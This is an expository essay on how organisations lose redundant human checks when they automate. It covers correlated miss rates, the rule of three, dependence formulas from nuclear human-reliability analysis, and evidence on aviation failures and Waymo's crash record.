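# Human oversight capacity in complex socio-technical systems and the loss of redundant checks

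## What redundant checks and oversight capacity are

Hospitals, airlines, public agencies and software firms keep errors from doing harm partly by giving several people a chance to notice each one. For example, a pharmacist reads the doctor's prescription before filling it, and a co-pilot watches the captain's approach to the runway. Automation may do the routine work better than people did, but fewer people then look at each case, and those who remain may get less practice at the work they would have to take over if the machine failed. Oversight capacity is, roughly, their ability to step in and correct what has gone wrong.

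Suppose a programmer at an online payment company changes the code that looks up each customer's spending limit, and the new code crashes if the limit field in a customer's record is empty. The programmer may spot the fault on rereading. A colleague also reads the change before it goes into use, and an automated analyser scans it for known patterns of error. If the fault gets through all three checks, an on-call engineer gets the alarms and can switch the new code off.

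The programmers, the analyser, the review rules and the company make up a *socio-technical system*, in which people, machines, rules and organisations produce a result together, so nobody can judge one of them alone. Even a brilliant reviewer adds very little with four minutes per change and no power to block one. Each of the four chances to find the fault is a *check*, a step at which a person or device can notice an error and stop or correct it before it causes harm. The engineer on call comes in late, so is a check only against harm that hasn't happened yet.

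A *redundant check* covers errors that another check should also catch. In engineering, redundancy is closer to insurance than to the waste the word suggests in everyday English. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of aviation, explains that a part is redundant if the system has a backup to take over when it fails. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Cook (1998) observed that the serious consequences of failure lead organisations to build up layers of such defences, including equipment, trained people, procedures and certificates.

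### How checks miss errors together

Suppose the company knew how each check handled the same 100 faulty changes. The colleague missed 20 of them, so the colleague's *miss rate*, the share of real errors that a check fails to notice, is 20 percent. The analyser missed 30, so its miss rate is 30 percent. These two rates alone don't show how many faults got past both checks.

To work out how many errors get past both checks, the company needs the *conditional miss rate*, which is the share of errors missed by one check that the next check also misses. If the analyser let through 6 of the 20 errors the colleague missed, its conditional miss rate is 30 percent, the same as its miss rate over all 100 errors. The two checks are then *independent*, meaning that one is no more likely to miss an error because the other missed it. But if the analyser let through 15 of those 20, its conditional miss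 rate is 75 percent, and 15 errors get past both checks instead of 6, even though each check on its own still misses as many errors as before.

Checks can also wrongly stop sound cases, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases stopped this way. If this rate were not recorded, a reviewer who rejected everything would look like a perfect detector (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*).

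Checks that share a weakness, an input or an assumption are not independent and can fail together, which is called a *common-cause failure*. For example, the colleague and the analyser might both rely on a specification that wrongly states that the limit field is never empty. Aircraft engines can fail together in the same way. Downer describes a three-engined Lockheed airliner on which several engines failed in one flight after the same maintenance staff had checked all three and refitted their oil lines without the sealing rings that stop leaks. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The industry had thought a fourfold failure so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault.

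### Duplicates and different means

The simplest way to add a check is to duplicate an existing one, using the same method and the same information. For example, a second colleague with the same training might read the same change against the same specification. This helps catch more or less random lapses, such as a tired reader skipping a line, but it doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket carried a duplicate guidance computer on its first flight in 1996. By Downer's account, the guidance software produced a number too big for the computer to handle, and the computer shut down and passed control to its identical backup, which shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason.

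*Functional redundancy* means that different people or devices can perform the same protective function, often by different means. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite signal, so a problem that affects one instrument may well not affect the others. The engineer on call and the colleague who read the code provide the same kind of redundancy. The engineer works from alarms and failed payments and may never have read the specification, in which case they cannot be misled by it.

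Checks that work by different means are less likely to fail from the same cause, but they still can. Downer notes that strong buffeting or damp could disable both a pressure gauge and a thermometer. Similarly, an engineer and a reviewer who trained in the same place may both assume that an empty field never occurs. Whether two checks are different therefore depends on the error, and a company that wants to know has to consider each type of error separately.

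### Formal and informal checks

Code review, the analyser and the on-call rota are formal checks. The organisation set them up, someone is responsible for them, and they appear in a diagram of the process. Accounts of human oversight of AI mostly concern such checks. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity and hold that an organisation has to designate and train people for it.

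Other checks arise incidentally. A clerk in a benefits office, whose whole job is to enter claims into a database, stops at one because the rent is twice what anyone else on that street pays. At the payment company, a support worker may mention that three callers in a row had the same trouble. These informal checks depend on people being near the work for some other reason. If the office automates data entry, it loses the clerk's check without anyone having decided to remove it, because the check was never officially recorded.

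The value of informal checks is easy to overstate. A clerk with a quota to fill may never pause over anything, and a hunch about an odd case can be a prejudice. Organisations rarely record what informal checks catch, so the miss rates and false-alarm rates of these checks are usually unknown, and their contribution may well be small.

### What oversight capacity consists of

An *overseer* is a person whose job is to notice and correct an automated system's errors. Several people may share this work. In Gaube and colleagues' scheme, an operator might watch individual outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases and a developer looks for drift over months.

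*Oversight capacity* is the ability of the available people to detect specified errors and act on them in time, given their skill, number, information and authority. Any of these can be lacking on its own. For example, an engineer may have the skill to recognise the fault at once but lack the authority to switch the code off without waking a manager for permission. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it creates an illusion of control.

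Headcount is a poor guide to oversight capacity. Gan and Gan give an example from academic peer review. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by about 60 percent between 2024 and 2025, and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach the decisions, rose by only 32 percent, so each handled 14.1 submissions instead of 11.6. The word "specified" in the definition matters for a similar reason. A team that is excellent at finding security holes may be mediocre at finding crashes, so its capacity has to be assessed separately for each.

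### Complexity and coupling

Two properties of the systems that overseers watch often make it impossible to list in advance everything that might go wrong, which makes the overseers' job harder. The sociologist Perrow describes both in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory of accidents.

*Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see or understand at the time. Perrow contrasts an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, with a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. *Tight coupling* means that effects spread before anyone can respond. The process cannot be delayed, its steps come in a fixed order, and there is little slack in time, supplies or staff. A system can have either property without the other.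 A dam is simple but tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. *Normal Accidents*, a page from the US government's patient-safety service, AHRQ PSNet, describes many health care organisations as complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals as tightly coupled as well.

Perrow built the theory on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Four things failed there. Three had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. Perrow writes that all of it might have melted but for the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. Whatever that person's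 formal duties, a newcomer's fresh look is the sort of help that an informal check gives.

People only partly understand such a system, in the sense that they may know every part and still not know which combinations of small faults will matter. A test covers only the combinations that somebody thought to try or that happened to turn up.

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 shows both properties in software, and the fault was similar to the one in the payment example. According to Google's report, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his weblog, the company had released new code region by region so that engineers could notice trouble in one region before going on to the next. But the faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the release. Each region was therefore a duplicate check with the same blind spot, and adding regions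 would not have helped. When someone later inserted a policy record with blank fields, the system copied it around the world within seconds, and the programs that read it crashed everywhere.

According to Cyber Security News, a trade site, Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and used an off switch within 40. They had the skill, information and authority to act, and they acted quickly, but the error spread in seconds. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports Google's view that a feature flag, a control for turning new code on gradually, project by project, would have exposed the fault in a trial environment. Such a flag loosens the coupling, much as separation rules between aircraft did for air traffic control in one of Perrow's examples.

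Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the two properties but call his conclusion too pessimistic. Researchers also dispute whether redundancy makes organisations safer.

### What automation leaves to people

When failures combine in unplanned ways, somebody has to work out what is happening. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, including the hardest interventions, which are needed when the process has gone wrong. An operator then needs more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily practice that built it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026)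 applies this argument to people who supervise AI agents, and there is some evidence that people's ability to work without assistance does decline.

The oversight capacity at risk is the *reserve*, which is what remains when the usual automated aid is missing or wrong. If the payment company's analyser is down, everyone knows it, and reviewers can slow down or hold changes back, but nothing warns them if the analyser is running and passes the faulty change as clean. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag, then reduces the reserve. After seeing the clean result, a colleague skims the change and misses the empty field that they would have caught on a careful reading.

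That colleague has not lost any skill. Gan and Gan distinguish between the reviewer who defers to the aid, the one whose competence has deteriorated, and the expert who hasn't been following the current situation. More training in reading code might help the second, but would probably do little for the other two.

Results achieved with the analyser running show little about the reserve. One way to measure it is with *seeded errors*, known errors placed among real cases to see how many the checkers catch. The company could plant fifty faults in otherwise sound changes, withhold the analyser's output, and count how many the reviewers find. Gan and Gan caution that the count holds only for the classes of error planted, and that the test cases should resemble those a real failure would bring. If the analyser fails because the software has changed into something it was never built to scan, the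 reviewers will also face unfamiliar code.

An organisation considering handing a check to a machine needs to answer three questions. The first is how much confidence is justified in the automated system when it acts on something people only partly understand. The evidence for this comes from test results, operating records, and the statistical limits on what a run of successes can prove. The second is what the overlapping human checks contribute. Probability and theories of organisation help answer this, as do experiments on people overseeing automated systems and clinical trials that add a second reader or replace a reader with a machine. The third is how to assess what is lost when human checks weaken or disappear. Here the sources are studies of skill, observations of workload in deployed systems, methods such as seeding errors, and accident inquiries. Inquiries can trace a single failure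 in detail but seldom record how often the same checks had worked before.

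## How much confidence tests and operating records can give

Suppose the payment company buys an automated system that issues refunds, and staff who check its first 1,000 refunds find no mistakes. The company can't tell from this record alone whether the system is perfect or makes mistakes too rarely for one to have turned up yet. But it can work out how high the system's error rate could be while still leaving a good chance of producing that record.

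### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the system gets any one refund wrong. The chance that it gets one right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run of 1,000 refunds would come up about once in 23,000 attempts if *p* were 1 percent, and 37 percent of the time if *p* were 0.1 percent. After such a run, the company can therefore dismiss an error rate of 1 percent but not one of 0.1 percent.

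Statisticians often rule out any failure rate *p* under which *n* trials without a failure would have less than a 5 percent chance. The highest rate not ruled out solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

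After 1,000 clean refunds, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3 percent. If the company then lets the system issue 100,000 refunds a day, as many as 300 a day could be wrong, though the true number may well be zero. Lowering the bound to one wrong refund a day would take 300,000 clean refunds, or three days at full volume. Lowering it to one a year would take three years. A clean record has to last about three times as long as the gap between failures that the company wants to establish.

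The calculation assumes that staff would have noticed any mistake, that future refunds will resemble past ones, and that each refund has the same chance of going wrong whatever happened to the others. Any of these assumptions may be false.

### Very low failure rates

A few wrong refunds are a nuisance that the company can correct, but aviation has much stricter requirements. A critical aircraft system is commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

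Nobody can test for such a rate directly. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years before failing. The first failure would take about 114,000 years with ten copies running at once, and about 114 years with 10,000. Budgets rarely cover more than ten copies, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

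Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one by one. After the first repair the program failed on 98 percent of inputs, and after the sixth on less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

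They also worked out what a tester can conclude from seeing no failures at all. If the tester starts with no opinion about the system and it runs for *t* hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of operation without a failure. The 3/*n* bound follows from the same initial lack of knowledge, so the two results express the same limit.

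Standards bodies have largely accepted this. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance that sets no numerical target for software errors because its writers had no way to estimate them with enough confidence. It asks for good engineering practice and documentation instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines, by contrast, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

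### What driverless cars have shown so far

A large fleet of driverless cars can record enough crashes to measure some kinds of harm, but rarer kinds remain uncertain. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing the same for injuries would take about 4 million miles without a reported injury.

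No real fleet will be perfect, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20 percent. The estimate would require data on 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reports over 270 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area. It estimates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That works out to about 3 of these severe crashes for Waymo's cars and about 58 for human drivers.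 Luck could hardly explain a gap that wide, so any serious doubt has to be about the estimate for human drivers.

The human figure depends on several judgements. Drivers don't report every minor collision, while Waymo has to report all its own. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that the company therefore applies a 32 percent correction to the human injury crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters.

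The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, also compared Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million Waymo miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, IIHS researchers reviewed 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. For crashes of that kind, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers, almost the same difference as in Waymo's own analysis.

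Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which Waymo vehicles, over 25.3 million miles, had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent cars with driver-assistance features.

Together these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the city streets where they run. The advantage seems largest at intersections. Clubic reports a 96 percent reduction in injury crashes there, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a study of 56.7 million miles by Kusano and colleagues also found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. But the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted, so these results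 don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

Results for single cities are less certain. IIHS found that Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and it estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would also have had none about 30 percent of the time.

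Waymo's record can't yet show much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, and even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The record also includes a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate counts every death regardless of fault. That rate also covers country roads and motorways, so it is a poor comparison for city driving. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace it would take about four decades to reach Kalra and Paddock's figure of 8.8 billion.

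All of this evidence concerns one company. ConsumerAffairs notes that other operators don't have to publish comparable mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### When a good record stops being a guide

An operating record shows how a system performed under particular conditions. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers have no general way to predict the difference. Waymo's comparison has the same limitation because its human benchmarks cover only surface streets. In May 2026 the company paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no crash in Phoenix connected with motorway construction, so the company evidently had better evidence of a problem than its crash count.

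Software updates cause a similar difficulty, because the operating record comes from a slightly different system. An update that repairs one fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the system. The strictest approach restarts the count of clean trials after every change, which is about right for a new way of deciding when to brake but too harsh for a corrected spelling mistake on a screen. The IIHS study used driving from 2021 to 2024, so its results aren't direct evidence about whatever software the cars run now.

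Tests can easily miss rare, severe failures even when nothing changes. If the refund system emptied a customer's account once in every million refunds, a trial of 1,000 refunds would have a 99.9 percent chance of missing the failure. At 100,000 refunds a day, it would happen about every ten days. A long record of small errors doesn't help much in estimating how often large ones happen, unless both have the same causes. The worst failures may also affect many copies of a system at once. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

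### Records earned under supervision

An operating record can also be misleading if people were catching the system's errors. Suppose a reviewer at the payment company checks each refund before it goes out, and 1,000 refunds reach customers without a mistake. The rule of three then gives a bound of 0.3 percent on the error rate of the system and the reviewer together. If the reviewer misses 20 percent of the system's errors, the bound on the system's own error rate is 0.3 percent divided by 0.2, or 1.5 percent. If the company removes the reviewer because the record is clean, up to 1,500 refunds a day could be wrong, instead of 300.

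The clean record shows less about the machine when the reviewer catches more of its errors. With a reviewer who misses only 2 percent of errors, the bound on the machine's error rate rises to about 15 percent. To calculate this bound, the company also has to know the reviewer's miss rate, which few organisations measure.

A log of what the reviewer stopped is much more informative, because every real error in it is a failure of the machine. But someone has to remove the false alarms, and in some work it is hard to know what would have happened without the intervention. Kalra and Paddock describe this problem in early road tests of self-driving cars, in which a trained operator almost always sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. After an intervention, the developers tried to work out whether the car would have crashed on its own. Their answer depended on the accuracy of their model of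 the car and the traffic. Operators could also miss hazards, as one did in 2018 when a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

Waymo's driverless miles largely avoid this problem because nobody sits at the wheel, although remote staff can still assist the cars on request. These miles are better evidence about the machine than the same number of supervised miles.

### What prior knowledge can add

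The calculations so far have relied only on how often the system has failed. Engineers also know how they built it and how similar systems have performed, and they can use Bayesian statistics to include this knowledge. They start with a *prior*, the probability they gave each possible failure rate before the test, and update it with the results.

In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, prior knowledge counts as extra hours of running without failure. If the engineers' knowledge is worth *b* hours and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another *b* + *t* hours without failing. Prior knowledge can help a great deal when the goal is modest. But if the goal is an even chance of a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, the engineers' knowledge has to be worth 999,000 hours, so nearly all the confidence comes from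 what they believed before the test.

Strong priors are difficult to justify. One source of prior confidence is a development method with a good history. But if an observer starts with no opinion about the method and it succeeds in ten projects out of ten, the probability that it fails in the next is still 1/12. That figure depends on the new project being like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way of measuring the similarity of software projects. Mathematical proof is another source, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several sources gives more confidence than any one of them, though not dramatically more, in Littlewood and Strigini's judgement.

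Researchers at City University in London later applied this reasoning to Kalra and Paddock's problem. One of them explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, that nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to those reasons. The researchers still found no easy way to support strong claims, because confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand.

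### Reliability calculated from redundancy

Engineers can also calculate a very small failure rate by multiplying larger ones. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a given period, testers can feasibly check that. Two such parts, either of which can do the job alone, have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing in that period if they fail independently. Downer argues that regulators depend on this calculation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a failure rate too low to observe in a laboratory, and manufacturers show that they meet it by calculating from redundant parts.

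The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent, which tests can't establish at these levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli give the example of program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, any two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent, when the system was hundreds of times less reliable than they had calculated.

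Risk calculations can leave out an important cause of failure, as they did for the British Airways 747 that lost all four engines to volcanic ash. Engineers thought even a single engine failure unlikely, and a 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine. Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures gave a negligible risk of losing all four, but this didn't account for ash, which can stop every engine at once. The aircraft was gliding 80 nautical miles from land and 180 from a usable runway. The engines restarted only after it sank below the ash cloud, and the crew landed in Jakarta.

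In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still gave ample thrust, but fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The designers had given each system its own pumps and fluid reservoirs, used power sources of different designs, and built the aircraft to resist shrapnel. The industry considered a triple hydraulic failure impossible and did not train crews for it. The pilots regained some control by varying the power of the remaining engines, and saved some of the passengers.

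The hydraulic systems failed because a failure in another part of the aircraft spread to them, not because they shared a defect. A calculation that covers only the hydraulics leaves that out. Downer uses an invented aircraft to show that extra parts can even increase the risk of disaster. The aircraft can fly on one engine, but each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent. With four, it rises to about 3.9 percent, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing every engine.

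Calculations of this kind can also shift uncertainty onto people. A device that decides which part has failed and switches to the backup would itself need a backup, and so on without end. Designers can avoid this by having the pilot decide. The FAA assesses the crew separately from the airframe, so the aircraft's figure excludes the chance that the pilot chooses wrongly. But pilots do choose wrongly, as happened near Kegworth in England in 1989, when a crew with trouble in one of their two engines shut down the other.

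Airliners have nevertheless turned out about as safe as regulators predicted. Downer attributes this to the FAA relying much less on these calculations than it appears to. The FAA has extensive records of earlier aircraft and requires new designs to resemble them closely, so most of its confidence comes from decades of flying and from accidents that exposed what the calculations had missed. Regulators of newer technologies seldom have such a history, so they have to rely much more directly on the calculations.

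## The arithmetic of overlapping checks

Engineers multiply failure rates for aircraft parts, and a company can do the same for the people and machines that check its work. Suppose the payment company improves both its code review and its automated analyser until each misses 10 percent of faulty changes. Of 1,000 faulty changes, the reviewer misses 100. If the two checks are independent, the analyser misses 10 percent of those 100, so 10 faulty changes, or 1 percent, get past both.

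The share of errors that get past both checks is the *joint miss rate*. It equals the miss rate of one check times the conditional miss rate of the other. Here it could range from zero, if the analyser caught all 100 faults the colleague missed and missed 100 others, to 10 percent, if both missed the same 100.

### Correlated misses

Statisticians describe how far two checks miss the same errors with a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that miss exactly the same errors. Score each check 1 when it misses an error and 0 when it catches one. If both checks have the miss rate *p*, each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus *p*². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, which gives

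joint miss rate = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two checks each miss an error with probability *p* and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². Positive correlation between their misses increases this joint miss rate. When *p* is 10 percent, a correlation of 0.1 raises the rate from 1 percent to 1.9 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5 percent.

The same correlation matters much more when the checks are good. If two checks each miss 10 percent of errors, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses nearly doubles the rate at which both miss the same error, compared with independent checks. If each misses 1 percent, the same correlation multiplies that rate by about 11, and if each misses 0.1 percent, by about 100. A company whose checks are already good will therefore usually gain more by making them less alike than by improving each one further.

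Checks can be correlated without influencing each other, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 faulty changes are plain faults, of which each check misses 5 percent, and 200 are subtle ones, of which each misses 30 percent. Each check then misses 40 plain faults and 60 subtle ones, or 10 percent overall as before. Even if the checks are independent within each group, 2 plain faults and 18 subtle ones get past both, for a total of 20 instead of the 10 expected if the checks were independent overall.

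One check can add to this by influencing another, for example when a reviewer makes less effort because someone else will look afterwards. Researchers have also measured correlated errors between AI models.

### The nuclear industry's formulas

Nuclear safety analysts have quantified this problem for decades. According to Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, even the first American reactor safety study did not treat human failures as independent. The best-known method comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980 draft, final version 1983). They considered a worker and an equally accurate colleague who should catch the worker's errors. The chance that the worker makes an error and the colleague misses it equals the worker's error rate squared only if the two people are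 independent, a situation Swain and Guttmann called "most unusual".

They proposed five levels of dependence instead. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out the formulas from the final handbook. In the table, *k* is the miss rate the later check would have if it were independent of the earlier one. The last two columns apply the formulas to two checks that each miss 10 percent.

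| Dependence | Formula for the conditional miss rate | Conditional miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Each formula is a weighted average of *k* and 1. The weight on 1 is 5 percent for low dependence, 14.3 percent for moderate and 50 percent for high. When both checks have the same miss rate, this weight equals the correlation ρ.

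Even under low dependence, an analyst can't credit a later check with catching more than 95 percent of the errors an earlier one missed, because the conditional miss rate never falls below 5 percent, however small *k* is. If two checks each miss one error in 1,000, the joint miss rate would be one in a million if they were independent, but the formula for low dependence gives about one in 20,000.

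Choosing a level of dependence is mostly a matter of judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close in time and space, when they belong to the same part of the plant, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. An analyst in doubt between two levels should choose the higher one, and should distrust any very low joint failure rate for one person checking another.

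They illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. If someone gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses, the firm's calculations offer no protection, so dependence is complete for that error. If the customer also works out the return separately, the two sets of arithmetic are independent. Checking a column of figures by adding it from top to bottom again is highly dependent on the original sum, but adding from the bottom up makes the dependence low. The first two cases involve the same customer and firm but fall at opposite ends of the scale because the errors are different.

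Yang and Park report that the handbook gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the weights from an experiment in which students ran a simulated reactor start-up. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from about 20 to 100 percent, all above the handbook's moderate level.

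These estimates are very uncertain. Each comes from 12 to 16 trials in which only one or two students failed at both actions, and the listed pairs all had at least one such joint failure, which pushes the estimates up. Yang and Park also had to assume the basic error rate, which they set at one in 1,000. The actions were successive steps by the same student, and one person's mistakes may well be more consistent than those of two people. The results cast doubt on the old weights but are too weak to support new ones.

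*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) shows that the formulas also have a mathematical flaw, because they are consistent with the laws of probability only when both failure rates are equal. If two checks miss 10 and 20 percent of errors and have high dependence, the formulas give a joint miss rate of 6 percent when the better check goes first and 11 percent when the worse one does. The 11 percent result is impossible, because the errors that both checks miss can't exceed the 10 percent that the better check misses.

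The formulas could be defended by taking *k*, as Swain and Guttmann do, to be the better check's miss rate without any influence from the worse one. Influence could then raise the better check's actual miss rate above 10 percent, and 11 percent would be possible. But a company can't determine *k* from the ordinary record of a check that always follows another.

Herberger and Boring also note that the formulas leave out negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. For example, an operator who fails to start one pump may be more likely to start the next one correctly. Negative dependence between checks is desirable. If the payment company chooses an analyser that is strongest on the faults its reviewers tend to overlook, the joint miss rate can fall below the 1 percent that independence would give.

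More recent work pays closer attention to why failures occur together. In 2021 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, presented a model for working out how the failure of one action changes the circumstances of later ones. Such models can make the judgement more careful, but even Swain and Guttmann say that analysts should use data on the dependence instead of the formulas where such data exist.

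### What removing a check costs

Organisations often justify removing a human check by showing that a machine is more accurate. If 10,000 faulty changes reached the payment company's analyser in a year and a better version missed only 200, its miss rate would be 2 percent, which no human reviewer comes close to. But a reviewer who caught 80 percent of those misses would leave only 40 faults, so removing that reviewer would increase the remaining faults fivefold, to 200. Removing a reviewer who caught only 30 percent of them would increase the remaining faults from 140 to 200.

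The less accurate of two reviewers may be the one worth keeping. Suppose a generalist misses 10 percent of all faults but 70 percent of those the analyser misses, because the generalist learned from the same specifications that the analyser uses. A specialist in unusual data misses 40 percent of all faults, mostly ones the analyser catches easily, but only 20 percent of those the analyser misses. The generalist looks far better when tested alone, but of the 200 faults a year that get past the analyser, the generalist stops 60 and the specialist stops 160.

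Removing a check therefore multiplies the number of undetected errors by one divided by its conditional miss rate, whatever its overall accuracy. This factor is 5 for the specialist and about 1.4 for the generalist.

The same calculation applies when the company replaces the lost reviewer with a better analyser. If the new analyser alone misses 100 faults, that is fewer than the 140 missed by the old analyser and the generalist together, but far more than the 40 missed by the old analyser and the specialist. A company that compares only the two analysers sees the miss rate halve in both cases.

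### Why a redundant check looks idle

A manager looking for savings will probably ask how many errors each check catches that the others would miss. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10 percent of errors. Of 1,000 errors, each check catches 900, and only 1 gets past all three. Any two of the checks together miss 10 errors, and the third catches 9 of those. Measured by these unique catches, each check accounts for less than 1 percent of the errors, so removing any one of them seems to do little harm.

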